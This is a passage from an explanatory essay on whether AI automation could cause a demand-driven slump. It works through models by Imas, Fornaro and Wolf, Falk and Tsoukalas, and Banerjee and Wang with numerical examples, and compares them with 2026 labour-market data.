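
But measured output is always income to someone. Suppose the 10,000 workers earned $100,000 each, or $1 billion in total, and the owner of the chips charges $300 million for the same work. That $300 million goes to power companies, chipmakers, technicians, lenders and the owner. The workers' former employers keep the other $700 million as profit or pass it on in lower prices. People still have the whole $1 billion, and total spending falls only if they spend less of it than the workers did and nobody borrows and spends the difference.

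Ghost GDP couldn't last long, because firms whose goods pile up in warehouses soon cut production, and GDP falls. In Citrini's own scenario, the economy is in recession by the spring of 2027. Much of what AI produces can't pile up, because a consultation that nobody orders never takes place, so a lack of customers would mostly leave chips idle.

### Citadel's reply

Two days after the memo came out, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). It pointed out that American unemployment was 4.28% and that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year.

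He also argued that the spiral has a limit. Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing than firms now use, which would push up its price, and firms would keep people for any task where AI became more expensive than they are. This limit protects some workers much more than others. If a person does a task for $50 and AI does it for $45, a modest rise in the price of computing saves the job. If AI does it for $5, computing would have to become ten times as expensive to save it.

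Citadel mainly argued that AI lowers costs, so firms charge less or earn more, and either way someone can afford to buy more. According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Citadel thought the scenario required income from work to collapse and income from capital to go entirely unspent. There is no historical reason to expect capital income to go unspent, since owners reinvest their profits, spend them or pay them in tax.

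Citadel is right that profits don't vanish, but it overstates what a slump requires. When the baker replaced the staff with machines, $240 moved from wages to profit. If the baker spends or invests $200 of it and leaves $40 in a drawer, $40 worth of bread goes unsold. A shortfall in spending like this is enough for a slump, and it can grow as firms respond to it.

Lichtenberg also described a period in Britain, in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person rose while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen has called it Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels. The period supports Citrini's fear that workers may gain little from new technology. But British firms still found buyers for their growing output, so stagnant wages alone don't make goods unsellable.

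### An old argument about gluts

The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued in 1803 that supply creates its own demand. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, illustrates this with Joe, who makes shoes, and Sally, who makes pizza. By making shoes, Joe gets something he can trade for pizza. If they don't trade, each is left with what they made. Kotlikoff adds that Joe and Sally may each doubt that the other will buy, and both might then stop making shoes and pizza and pick wild berries instead.

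Ricardo agreed with Say that firms could make too many shoes, but not too much of everything at once. Thomas Malthus thought a general glut was possible if the rich saved too much and used their savings to build more capacity than anyone needed. The Swiss economist Sismondi blamed gluts on low wages, which left workers unable to buy what they made. He mocked Ricardo's indifference to workers by imagining the king of England alone on his island, turning a crank while automata did all the country's work.

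Keynes revived Malthus's side of the argument during the Great Depression. He observed that when a household decides to save, it doesn't order anything in place of the goods it would have bought. Firms decide separately how much to invest, and they may want to invest less than households want to save.

Suppose households in the bread economy always save a seventh of their income, which is $100 when they earn $700, but the mill wants to borrow only $40. Then $60 worth of bread goes unsold, so the bakery bakes less and pays out less. Households earn less and therefore save less. Output keeps falling until income reaches $280, when households save only $40. Real households would draw on their savings before their income fell that far, but output would still fall.

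Most economic models of AI leave this mechanism out. Gries and Naudé (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, found almost no growth models with AI in which weak demand could hold output back. They built one to explain why progress in AI had coincided with low unemployment, weak growth in wages and productivity, and rising inequality. Eight years later, Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, looked through a collection of forecasts of AI's effect on growth. The forecasts varied widely, but none was negative, and he saw no discussion of a collapse in demand in the papers behind them.

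### What a slump would require

For AI to reduce total output through weak demand, five things have to be true:

- Wages fall as a share of income.
- Machines do not consume.
- Owners spend less of their extra income than workers would have spent.
- Investment does not absorb what the owners save.
- Governments and central banks do not make up the difference.

The American labour share is at a record low but still above half, whereas in stories of collapse it is usually near zero. Imas expects people to keep an advantage for some time in work that needs physical presence, trust or a decision that the law requires a human to make. In that case the labour share would fall gradually, and faster in some industries than in others.

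Economies have grown even though machines, such as looms, do not buy what they produce. AI would differ from earlier machines only in how much income it could move from workers to owners.

Owners probably spend less of each extra dollar than workers do. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) draws on research by the economists Mian, Straub and Sufi, and assumes that capitalists spend about 1 cent more a year for each extra dollar of wealth. It also assumes that wealth earns 5.5% a year. A shareholder who becomes $1 million richer would then receive another $55,000 a year and spend $10,000 of it, which is a marginal propensity to consume (MPC) of about 0.18. Workers in the model spend everything they earn.

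Mian, Straub and Sufi also found that the saving of the richest 1% of Americans closely fits a model in which people value wealth itself as well as what it buys. This is evidence against Imas's view that few people want wealth for its own sake. But we can't infer from it how the rich would behave if they had ten times as much money and AI had invented new things to buy.

The effect on consumption also depends on who loses the income. In Citrini's scenario, it is mostly well-paid professionals, who save more than low-paid workers do. Moving $100 to a shareholder with an MPC of 0.2 cuts consumption by $70 if the money comes from a cleaner with an MPC of 0.9, but by only $40 if it comes from a lawyer with an MPC of 0.6. The lawyer can also live on savings for a while, which is why Citrini expects the damage to appear late.

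### Imas's model

Imas begins with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. Once machines do all the fishing and picking, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

He then turns the story into a simple model. Some purchases, which he calls baseline consumption, don't depend on current income. If baseline consumption is B, those purchases become income of B. People spend a share m of it, which becomes income again, and so on:

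Y = B + mB + m²B + … = B / (1 − m)

Here m is the average MPC, weighted by each group's share of income. Imas gives workers an MPC of 0.9 and owners 0.2. With a labour share of 0.60, m is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Baseline consumption of 38 then supports output of 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100.

Now AI cuts the labour share to 0.05 and prices fall by 30%. The average MPC drops to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235. Because people already have nearly all they want, lower prices raise baseline consumption only to 40. Output falls to 40 / 0.765, or about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

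The table splits these totals between workers and owners, and adds a case in which something keeps output at 100.

| | Before AI | After AI, in Imas's example | After AI, if output stayed at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 52.3 | 100 |
| Wages | 60 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 49.7 | 95 |

Owners end up with more income even though output almost halves. Workers lose 57.4, and keeping output at 100 would reduce that loss by only 2.4. Nearly all of their loss comes from the fall in the labour share, so a government that only prevented the slump would hardly help them.

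Imas thinks the labour share would have to fall a long way before output shrank. His own numbers don't quite bear that out. If baseline consumption grows by a factor g, output falls whenever the labour share drops below

(0.8 − 0.38g) / 0.7

The result depends heavily on how much more people buy when goods get cheaper. In his example, g is 40/38 and the threshold is 57%, only 3 percentage points below the initial labour share. If cheaper goods raised baseline consumption by half, the threshold would be 33%. If baseline consumption rose above 80, output would grow even with no wages.

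The United States has already been through a mild version of this shift, as its labour share fell from 63.9% to 52.7% between 2000 and 2026. With Imas's marginal propensities to consume and no investment, output would have dropped by 18% if baseline consumption had not risen, and preventing any drop would have required a rise of at least 22%. Output grew instead, which suggests that new wants, investment, borrowing or government spending can offset a shift of this size when it takes a quarter of a century.

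Baseline consumption in the example rises to 40 even though workers now earn a total of 2.6. Those who keep buying groceries must be using savings, loans or government transfers. The example also leaves out the further fall in output that would follow when that money ran out.

### Could people have enough of everything?

Imas took the idea of satiation from an essay by the economist Luis Garicano about artificial light. The real price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people didn't use 40,000 times as much of it, because more light is worth almost nothing once every room is bright enough.

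But people who spent less on light spent the savings on other things. Imas himself doubts that anyone reaches a point of wanting nothing more, and lists things earlier generations never thought to want, such as air conditioning, foreign travel, cosmetic surgery and video games. Citadel made the same argument by citing Keynes, who wrongly predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would lead to a 15-hour working week. Productivity rose, but people kept working to buy more and better things.

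A slump doesn't require complete satiation, though. An owner who still wants a larger yacht may be in no hurry to buy it. If she spends 20 cents of each extra dollar this year and plans to spend the rest over the next thirty, firms will still be short of customers this year, unless someone borrows her savings in the meantime. (Whether the things she buys would involve any human work is a separate question.)

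### If owners invest what they don't spend

In Imas's basic model, money that owners don't spend drops out of the model. He calls this a strong assumption and then adds investment, which makes up 15% of output before AI arrives. He doesn't give the new level of baseline consumption, but a value of 23 reproduces his results. Adding investment of 15 gives 38, which supports the same output as before (38 / 0.38 = 100).

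After AI cuts the labour share to 0.05, people would consume only 46.5 of an output of 100, with 23 coming from baseline consumption and 23.5 from spending out of income. Investment would have to rise from 15 to 53.5 for all the output to be sold. If firms instead keep investing 15% of whatever they produce, output falls to 23 / (0.765 − 0.15), or about 37. That is lower than in the model without investment, because firms that sell less also invest less.

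Falling interest rates are supposed to keep output from going unsold. When people save more, lenders compete for borrowers and rates fall. A warehouse that would earn 2% a year isn't worth building with money borrowed at 3%, but it is at 1%. The natural rate of interest is the rate at which the economy has full employment. If that rate is minus 2%, actual rates may not be able to fall far enough, because savers can hold cash, which earns zero, instead of paying someone to borrow from them.

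Imas thinks investing more than half of output is unrealistic unless AI creates many more profitable uses for capital. Trammell and Patel think AI would create them. Imas told Patel that Trammell had read the essay and objected that its conditions for a shrinking economy were very implausible. Imas had replied that this was the point of writing it. Patel found it absurd to suppose that people with AI able to do any job wouldn't want to build more data centres to run it.

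Recent investment supports their view so far. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) lists strong AI-related investment among the reasons global growth held up until early 2026. With Imas's MPCs, a fall of 3 percentage points in the labour share would reduce American consumption by 2.1% of GDP before any knock-on effects. American investment in AI hardware has also risen by 2.1% of GDP since 2022. The match is a coincidence, and much of the hardware is imported, but the comparison shows that an investment boom can be large enough to offset a noticeable shift away from wages.

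It is harder to say how long investment could do this. Like Bukharin's loom makers, the firms that build data centres depend on sales further along the chain, so the orders they receive could fall when the economy most relied on them. The boom could continue without consumers if owners wanted more machines for their own sake, as in the coal and iron economy. Output would then hold up, but once robots built the data centres, little of the investment would go to wages.

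### A slump without a collapse

Trammell and Imas call the conditions for a lasting collapse implausible, but Fornaro and Wolf show that a much smaller change could cause an ordinary recession. In their model, raising the share of tasks that machines perform from 40% to 43% also raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43%. With full employment, output would eventually grow by 10%.

Workers spend all their wages, so output settles where owners' income equals what owners spend on consumption and investment. That spending doesn't change if the central bank leaves the real interest rate alone. Suppose owners spend 40. If their share of income rises from 40% to 43%, output falls from 40 / 0.40 = 100 to 40 / 0.43, or about 93.

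Output falls by 7% although the economy could produce 10% more. Owners still receive 40, while wages drop from 60 to 53. Investment doesn't make up for the lost spending, because firms expect lower sales, and this cancels out their reason to buy more machines. Each firm still gains by automating, even though firms together sell less.

A central bank can turn this slump into a boom by setting interest rates to keep everyone employed. Investment rises first, as firms build the machines they need. Workers consume less for a time but more in the end. Once output reaches 110, their 57% share is worth 62.7, compared with 60 at the start.

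Fornaro and Wolf see two obstacles. The first is inflation. Machines take over tasks at once, but productivity gains arrive slowly, so firms will employ everyone only if labour becomes cheaper. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms. If the pay of a worker on $30 an hour has to fall by 2% in real terms and her employer won't cut it, prices have to rise by about 2%. The central bank must then accept either higher inflation or higher unemployment, even though productivity is growing fast.

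The other obstacle appears later, when the investment boom ends. Workers' smaller share of income keeps consumption weak, so the natural interest rate falls and may drop below zero. If it does, the central bank can't cut rates far enough, and the economy stays below full employment. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, safe bonds start out paying only about 0.5% after inflation, so there is little room to cut. A country with higher rates could absorb a larger shift in income away from workers before its central bank ran out of room to cut.

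American interest rates are not near zero, so the Federal Reserve has room to cut them, but inflation of 3.7% makes cutting risky. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggested that elevated interest rates and inflation may be making employers reluctant to hire. Fast productivity growth, high inflation and weak hiring match what Fornaro and Wolf predict for the early stages of automation. But AI may not be the cause, since the BIS reports that a conflict in the Middle East set off an energy crisis in early 2026.

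Fornaro and Wolf suggest helping the central bank by subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour. In their model, a subsidy holds down prices by making workers cheaper to hire, and it also raises workers' income. They call their numbers highly speculative and say they are not predicting a slump.

Governments could also act in other ways, and Imas expects political pressure to force them to act before GDP shrinks. He told Patel that a quick rise in unemployment of even 2 or 3 percentage points would become a national emergency, and that the pandemic had shown how fast governments can spend in an emergency. He worried more about a gradual change, in which people keep finding jobs but at lower pay. Telephone operators went through this between 1920 and 1940, when automatic exchanges gradually replaced them. Citrini is less hopeful. Governments collect much of their revenue from wages,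 so in its scenario they have less money just when more people need help.

### When people save too little

*Robots Are Us*, a paper by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs, describes a different way for AI to make an economy poorer. In this scenario, firms sell everything they make, but the economy gradually runs short of buildings and equipment.

In the model, people work when young and live on their savings when old. Capital and computer code produce corn, which stands for all the goods that machines can make. Human workers write code or provide prayers, which stand for services that only people can perform. The old spend everything before they die, so each generation's capital comes from what the young save out of their wages.

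Suppose code starts to last much longer. At first programmers earn and save more, because their work will stay useful for years, and the economy grows. But as old code accumulates, firms need less new code. Kotlikoff describes young programmers as competing with dead ones. For example, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 can keep beating people at chess, so nobody needs a better one for that purpose. Programmers move into producing prayers, wages fall in both jobs, and the young save less. The next generation has less capital to work with, which reduces output and lowers wages again.

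Imas reports one of the paper's simulations, in which the young save relatively little and the share of code that survives from one generation to the next rises from zero to 70%. National income rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. The capital stock shrinks by 65% and wages fall by 25%. In a version where people save much more, the same technology leaves them permanently better off.

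Kotlikoff calls this a case of demand destroying supply, because the young can't afford to buy enough capital. It differs from Citrini's spiral in almost every other respect. In Citrini's story, income moves from people who spend to people who save, while in *Robots Are Us* it moves the other way.

| | Too little spending | Too little saving |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains income | Rich owners who save most of it | Older owners who spend it |
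| Machines and buildings | Stand idle | Become scarce |
| Interest rates | Fall | Rise |
| How long it takes | Months or years | Generations |

These signs would help to tell the two apart. The richest 1% tend to accumulate wealth instead of spending it before they die, which fits the first better. Many ordinary retirees do live on their savings, but they own much less of the capital. Each period in *Robots Are Us* also lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives pension funds and governments time to respond. Kotlikoff says journals have repeatedly rejected the paper as too conjectural.

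### The record so far

American firms are not struggling to sell what they make. Their inventories shrank for five straight quarters up to mid-2026, and GDP grew at an annual rate of more than 4% in the third quarter.

The job market is harder to read. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and unemployment fell to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explained that unemployment fell because about 178,000 people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost 31,000 jobs, while manufacturers added 13,000 with the help of AI investment. Hourly wages had risen 3% in a year, less than prices. (A broader measure of hourly pay was still rising slightly faster than prices in the third quarter.)

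Some economists see a shortage of workers in these figures. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, one of those Rainey quoted, called the report "awesomely strong" and said employers couldn't add many jobs because most people who wanted one already had one. That would be the opposite of mass unemployment caused by AI. But the unemployment rate excludes people who have given up looking for work, so it could leave out some people displaced by AI.

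Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune. The total is smaller than the bank's estimate of 319,000 extra construction jobs connected with data centres. The count relies on companies' own explanations, and Patel suggested that some may blame AI for ordinary layoffs. Imas worried that others may lay people off to avoid looking behind the times. The count also leaves out people whom companies would have hired without AI. Imas saw a possible sign of this among junior software developers, whose employment was growing a little more slowly than its earlier trend.

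None of these figures looks like a collapse in demand, but they don't rule out Citrini's scenario either. Unemployment in the memo is also still fairly low in the autumn of 2026, and the recession comes the following spring.

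## Why firms may automate more than is good for their own sales

In Citrini's scenario, companies keep replacing staff even as the layoffs reduce their own sales. A company may foresee this and still profit from another layoff, because other companies bear much of the lost sales. Suppose a town has five restaurants of the same size, and one of them replaces a cook with a machine. That restaurant keeps everything it saves on the cook's pay. The cook now eats out less, but he used to divide his meals among all five restaurants, so the other four bear most of the drop in his spending.

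Economists call such a side effect on others an externality. It can cost a group of firms money even if a central bank keeps total spending steady, since spending may shift to other industries or places.

### How wages create markets for other firms

Economists first studied this kind of spillover in poor countries with few factories. In a 1943 paper on Eastern and South-Eastern Europe, Paul Rosenstein-Rodan observed that workers in a new shoe factory would spend only a little of their pay on shoes, so a factory that opened alone might fail. If many industries started together, in what economists call a big push, the workers in each would buy what the others made.

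Suppose a factory pays $100,000 in wages however much it sells, and has no other costs. If it opens alone, it sells $90,000 worth of goods and loses $10,000. If twenty different factories open at once, their workers' spending raises each one's sales to $110,000, and each makes a profit of $10,000.

Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny turned the idea into a formal model in 1989. In one version, factories pay workers more than their previous work did, and the workers spend part of the extra pay on other factories' products. A factory's profit therefore understates how much it adds to demand. A country can stay poor because no investor wants to build the first factory.

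### The layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) describe firms that shrink one another's markets. According to Boston University's press release, *New BU Research Reveals an "AI Layoff Trap"*, firms keep what they save by replacing workers but don't pay for the economic damage.

In the model, N identical firms sell in the same market. A person does a task for a wage w and AI does it for c, so automating a task saves

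s = w − c

A displaced worker makes up a share η of the lost pay, through a new job or benefits, and spends a share λ of income in the sector. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task costs more to hand over. If each firm has L tasks, firm i's profit is

π_i = Π_0 + L(sα_i − ℓᾱ − kα_i²/2)

where Π_0 is profit without any automation, α_i is the share of its tasks the firm automates, ᾱ is the average share across all N firms, and k measures how quickly the cost of installing AI rises. A firm's own decision makes up only 1/N of the average. Automating a little more adds s − ℓ/N − kα_i per task to its profit, so it stops at

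α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose together, they would count all the lost sales and stop at

α = (s − ℓ)/k

(Both shares have to lie between zero and one.)

With w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1, automating a task saves a firm 0.7 and reduces total demand for the firms' products by 0.35. If there are five firms, each bears a fifth of that lost demand, or 0.07, so each automates 63% of its tasks (0.7 − 0.07). The firms would make the most profit as a group if each automated 35% (0.7 − 0.35).

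Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does. The firm saves $70 by automating it. The displaced worker is $70 worse off and would have spent half of that in the sector, so the sector's sales fall by $35. The firm that automated loses $7 of those sales, and its four rivals together lose the other $28. The table shows one firm's change in profit compared with no automation anywhere, assuming each firm has 1,000 tasks.

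| | The other four automate 35% | The other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +$6,125 | −$1,715 |
| This firm automates 63% | +$10,045 | +$2,205 |

Moving from 35% to 63% earns the firm another $3,920 whatever its rivals do. Since all five make the move, each ends up with $2,205 instead of $6,125. The firms could promise one another to hold back, but each would gain by breaking the promise, as in any prisoner's dilemma. In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, the writer John Ganz (2026) calls the argument Marx's theory of coercive competition in the language of conventional economics, because competition forces each firm to do something that undermines the conditions all of them need.

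More competition makes the problem worse. A single firm would automate 35% of its tasks, two would each automate 52.5%, and twenty would each automate 68%. As the number of firms grows, the share approaches 70%, the level at which automation adds nothing to profits.

The problem is worse when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If AI costs $80 a task, automating a task saves $20 but reduces sales by $35, so the firms would do best to automate nothing. Yet each of the five automates 13% of its tasks and ends up $2,795 poorer.

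These calculations leave out the effect on customers. The firms produce as much as before, but people spend less on it, so prices fall. Anyone who still has the income to buy from the firms gains part of what the firms lose. If AI also produces more per task than a person, each firm has a further reason to automate, because it can take customers from its rivals. When they all do so, no firm's market share grows and the gap between 63% and 35% widens, but there are also more goods for people to buy.

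### A tax on automated tasks

Falk and Tsoukalas propose charging each firm for the sales it costs its rivals. The tax on each automated task is

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

which comes to $28 in the example. The firm then compares a saving of $70 with a tax of $28 and its own lost sales of $7, and it automates 35% of its tasks.

At that level each firm pays $9,800 in tax. If the government keeps the money, each firm is $3,675 worse off than it was before AI. If the government divides the revenue equally among the firms, however much each one automates, each keeps the full gain of $6,125. The money could also go to displaced workers or pay for retraining. If this helps them recover 60% of their lost pay instead of 30%, each automated task costs the sector only $20 in sales, the tax falls to $16, and the best level of automation for the firms rises to 50%. A tax on profits would not change the firms'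 choice in this model, because the level of automation that gives a firm the most profit before tax also gives it the most after tax.

The tax would be hard to collect, because officials would need to know how many tasks each firm had automated. Payroll records, AI purchases and audits would help them estimate this for an accounting firm that used to employ fifty people, but would help less for a new firm that never employed anyone. If only one country taxed automation, it could also lose work to firms abroad.

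The claims for the automation tax have become more modest over time. In March, Falk and Tsoukalas said that falling wages, new firms and transfers could not remove the gap. In an early abstract, they added that "only" an automation tax could, but the abstract that Ganz quoted in August does not include the word "only". The version of 21 November 2026 also softens the claims.

The formulas show why an unqualified "cannot" was too strong. If the wage fell from $100 to about $32, close to the cost of AI, none of the five firms would automate and the gap would close, but the workers would be little better off than if they had lost their jobs. The gap would also close if transfers replaced all of a displaced worker's lost pay. If AI cost $80 a task and the market had room for only one firm, that firm would automate nothing.

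### How much depends on the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Firms automate | Best for them jointly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 63% | 35% | 28 points |
| Owners spend half their profits in the sector | 58% | 35% | 23 points |
| The $30 for AI goes to people who spend half of it in the sector | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| Displaced workers recover 90% of their pay | 69% | 65% | 4 points |
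| Workers spend 5% of their income in the sector | 69.3% | 66.5% | 2.8 points |

Owners' spending has a limited effect because it too spreads across all five firms. Re-employment matters much more. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs than the ones they lost, the gap would reverse and firms would automate too little, because their rivals would collect most of the extra spending. Past layoffs give little reason to expect this. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found in 1993 that displaced American workers had large, lasting earnings losses.

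The last row is a serious problem for the original example, which assumes that a displaced worker would have spent half of any extra income at the same five firms. Accountants, for instance, spend little of their income on accounting services. Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at a single sector understates the lost sales, because laid-off accountants also buy less from restaurants and garages.

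That is true, but a wider market also includes more of the spending that replaces theirs. Owners who never eat at the five restaurants still buy houses and cars, and AI companies pay electricians and chipmakers. If the "sector" is the whole economy, how much spending is lost depends on whether owners' savings fund investment, which is the same point Citrini and Citadel disagree about. The case for the spillover is strongest for a town or region, where workers do much of their shopping nearby and the money paid for AI goes elsewhere.

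### The big push in reverse

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) study such a region. Its firms, such as law practices and design studios, all use AI already. Each can keep a full team of specialists who work with the AI, or let the AI take over much of the team's work. A full team costs the same in good years and bad, but it provides a better service, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales. An automated firm has a smaller payroll and pays an AI supplier outside the region for each job.

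This invented example follows their equations. A full team costs a firm $1 million a year, and automation cuts payroll to $400,000. A firm with a full team pays 10 cents of each dollar of sales in AI fees, and an automated firm pays 50 cents. Outside clients spend $1.1 million a year at each firm, and local workers spend half their wages at these firms. The owners live elsewhere. Each firm then sells $1.6 million a year if all firms keep their teams and $1.3 million if all automate.

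| One firm's profit | All others keep teams | All others automate |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its team | $440,000 | $170,000 |
| It automates | $400,000 | $250,000 |

A firm does best by doing what the others do, so both outcomes are stable, even though every firm earns $190,000 more when all of them keep their teams. A firm that rebuilt its team alone in an automated region would earn $80,000 a year less.

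Much of the missing money goes to the AI supplier, whose fees rise from $160,000 to $650,000 per firm, so local ownership doesn't solve the problem. If residents owned every firm and spent their profits as workers spend their wages, each firm would sell $2 million if all firms kept their teams and about $1.47 million if none did, and both outcomes would still be stable. Falk and Tsoukalas found that owners who spend locally narrow the gap, but in Banerjee and Wang's model such owners can make the trap possible for a wider range of technologies.

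Falling wages make the trap less likely because they make a team cheaper to rebuild, but they don't always remove it. The trap can also disappear if displaced workers find new jobs quickly. In the example, once those workers replace two-thirds of their lost earnings and spend that money in the region, a firm no longer loses by being the only one to rebuild its team.

### Expectations and a temporary transfer

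Firms can't reorganise overnight, so their expectations of one another matter. If they care only about this year's profit, they all rebuild their teams when more than two-thirds of firms still have them, and all automate when fewer do. Suppose instead that firms look ahead, discount future profits at 5% a year, can reorganise every two years on average, and pay nothing to switch. Whenever more than 36% of firms start with teams, firms will rebuild if they expect the others to rebuild and automate if they expect the others to automate, so two regions with the same firms and technology could end up very differently.

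A small technical improvement can also start a wave of automation. If automated firms improved enough that AI fees took 48 cents of each dollar instead of 50, the threshold for firms that care only about this year's profit would rise from two-thirds to 93%. Below 47.5 cents, keeping teams would no longer be a stable outcome.

Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay the firms that keep teams. When half the firms in the example have teams, each automated firm would pay $105,000 a year and each firm with a team would receive $105,000. A firm would earn $20,000 more by automating than by keeping a team if there were no transfer, but the transfer would make keeping a team $190,000 more profitable than automating. The total paid equals the total received, so the government needs no money, and the payments stop once every firm has rebuilt its team.

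Recruiting and training a team also costs money, so rebuilding isn't always worthwhile. With the same 5% rate and two-year wait, the total gains to the region's workers and firm owners would exceed the cost of rebuilding every team if each team cost less than about $3.7 million to rebuild.

China and California already run similar schemes for electric cars, in which carmakers that sell too few buy credits from those that sell more. Chinese carmakers paid one another 10.9 billion yuan for credits in 2021. Compliance would be harder to check for teams of specialists than for electric cars, which officials can count, because a firm could keep a few nominal specialists on staff and report them as a team.

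The two policies differ because firms face different incentives in the two models. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm gains by automating more even when all its rivals hold back, so the tax has to stay for as long as displaced workers lose income. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a firm wants to keep its team if the others keep theirs, so it needs help only until enough of them are keeping their teams. The policies also have different goals, since the tax is meant to hold automation at 35% and the transfer is meant to bring back every team.

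For example, a temporary transfer would make sense for architects if clients paid enough extra for human work and rivals' layoffs were the main threat to that work. It would be the wrong policy for call centres if AI did the same job for less, because firms would automate again as soon as the payments stopped. As AI improves, more work is likely to fall into the second group. When Banerjee and Wang call keeping teams the best outcome, they count only the region's workers and the owners of its firms, not the people elsewhere who receive the fees that leave the region.

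### Who receives the gains

The two models offer little information about differences between households. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) gives households different skills and amounts of wealth. They live on wages, returns on capital and a share of the profits from automation, so a low-skilled person may be partly protected, but only if they have savings.

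In a pessimistic scenario, automation replaces low-skilled work, makes it harder for people to move into skilled jobs, and makes existing equipment obsolete sooner. Total consumption falls from 1.25 to 0.61 in the model's units. In an optimistic scenario, AI raises productivity more and these effects are weaker, so total consumption rises from 1.25 to 1.47. Even then, low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17% less than they would without automation.

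An earlier version of the paper had "demand externality" in its title, but the July 2026 version warns against blaming the fall in consumption on weak demand alone. Prices in the model adjust until everything sells, so firms don't lose customers the way the restaurants do.

The two scenarios don't isolate the effect of ownership either, because households receive 45% of the automation profits in both. In the pessimistic scenario, only about 1% of output goes to owners outside the household sector, while replacing worn-out and obsolete equipment takes 36%, up from 11% without automation. The assumed effect of automation on low-skilled workers matters far more. If automation helped them into skilled jobs instead of keeping them out, consumption would be 1.16 rather than 0.61 with the same amount of automation. Bayraktar uses American data on AI use, share ownership and spending habits to place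 the current economy near the boundary between the two scenarios.

### Evidence of the effect

There doesn't seem to be any estimate of how much one firm's use of AI has reduced other firms' sales. The available evidence is mostly about jobs. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) describes studies that found weaker employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as customer service, while employment among older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. This suggests that some firms need fewer people, but it doesn't show whether their rivals lost customers.

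Falk and Tsoukalas suggested looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs as a sign of excessive automation, since technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. American corporate profits rose 22.8% in the year to mid-2026. This is evidence against a large effect so far, although a boom in AI investment could hide a small one.

Companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI by October 2026, too few to have had much effect on sales. If each laid-off worker were still losing $70,000 a year, the lost income would be about $15 billion a year, or less than 0.05% of American GDP. Even if people would have spent all of it at firms that were automating, those firms' sales would have been only slightly higher. The total could be larger if companies have also stopped hiring, and a town that lost its largest office employer could suffer far more than the national figure suggests.

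## What the owners of AI would buy from people

When a restaurant replaces its cook with a machine, the owner has more money to spend. If she spends it on piano lessons, a piano teacher gains some of what the cook lost, but if she buys a car that robots made entirely, including mining the ore, nobody earns a wage from it. Once machines can do every job and buy nothing from people, wages depend mainly on how often human buyers would still rather have a person do the work. AI owners would have most of the money to pay for that work.

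### From profits to wages

Four numbers determine how much of the owners' income reaches workers:

wages = owners' income × share consumed × share of that spent on human-provided goods × labour's share of their price

Human-provided goods are things that buyers value partly because a person made or delivered them, such as piano lessons. Suppose AI owners receive 900 a year and consume 30% of it, or 270. They spend 40% of the 270, or 108, on human-provided goods. If workers get 80% of the price, and the owners of premises and equipment get the rest, wages are

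900 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 86.4

The piano teacher may then hire a singer for a party. If workers spend half their wages on human-provided goods, each unit of wages creates another 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and total wages are

86.4 + 34.6 + 13.8 + … = 86.4 / (1 − 0.4) = 144

The next table checks that the money adds up when owners' savings pay for new machines.

| What people buy | Owners spend | Workers spend | Becomes wages | Becomes owners' income |
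|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-provided goods | 108 | 72 | 144 | 36 |
| Machine-made consumer goods | 162 | 72 | 0 | 234 |
| New machines | 630 | 0 | 0 | 630 |
| Total | 900 | 144 | 144 | 900 |

Wages come to 14% of total income. Halving the share of their income that owners consume, or the share of their consumption that goes to human-provided goods, would cut wages from 144 to 72. Halving labour's share of the price of those goods would cut wages to 54, because workers would also earn less from one another.

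Labour's share of the price therefore has the strongest effect on wages for a given percentage change. But that share can't rise much above 80%, and even at 100% wages would be only 216. If owners consumed everything they earned, wages would be 480. The share of their income that owners consume probably matters most in practice, because it could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly everything.

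Growth in owners' income alone would raise wages but not their share of total income. If owners' income rose tenfold and nothing else changed, wages would rise from 144 to 1,440 and still make up 14% of all income. If owners also cut the share of their income they consumed from 30% to 3%, wages would stay at 144 and make up less than 2% of all income.

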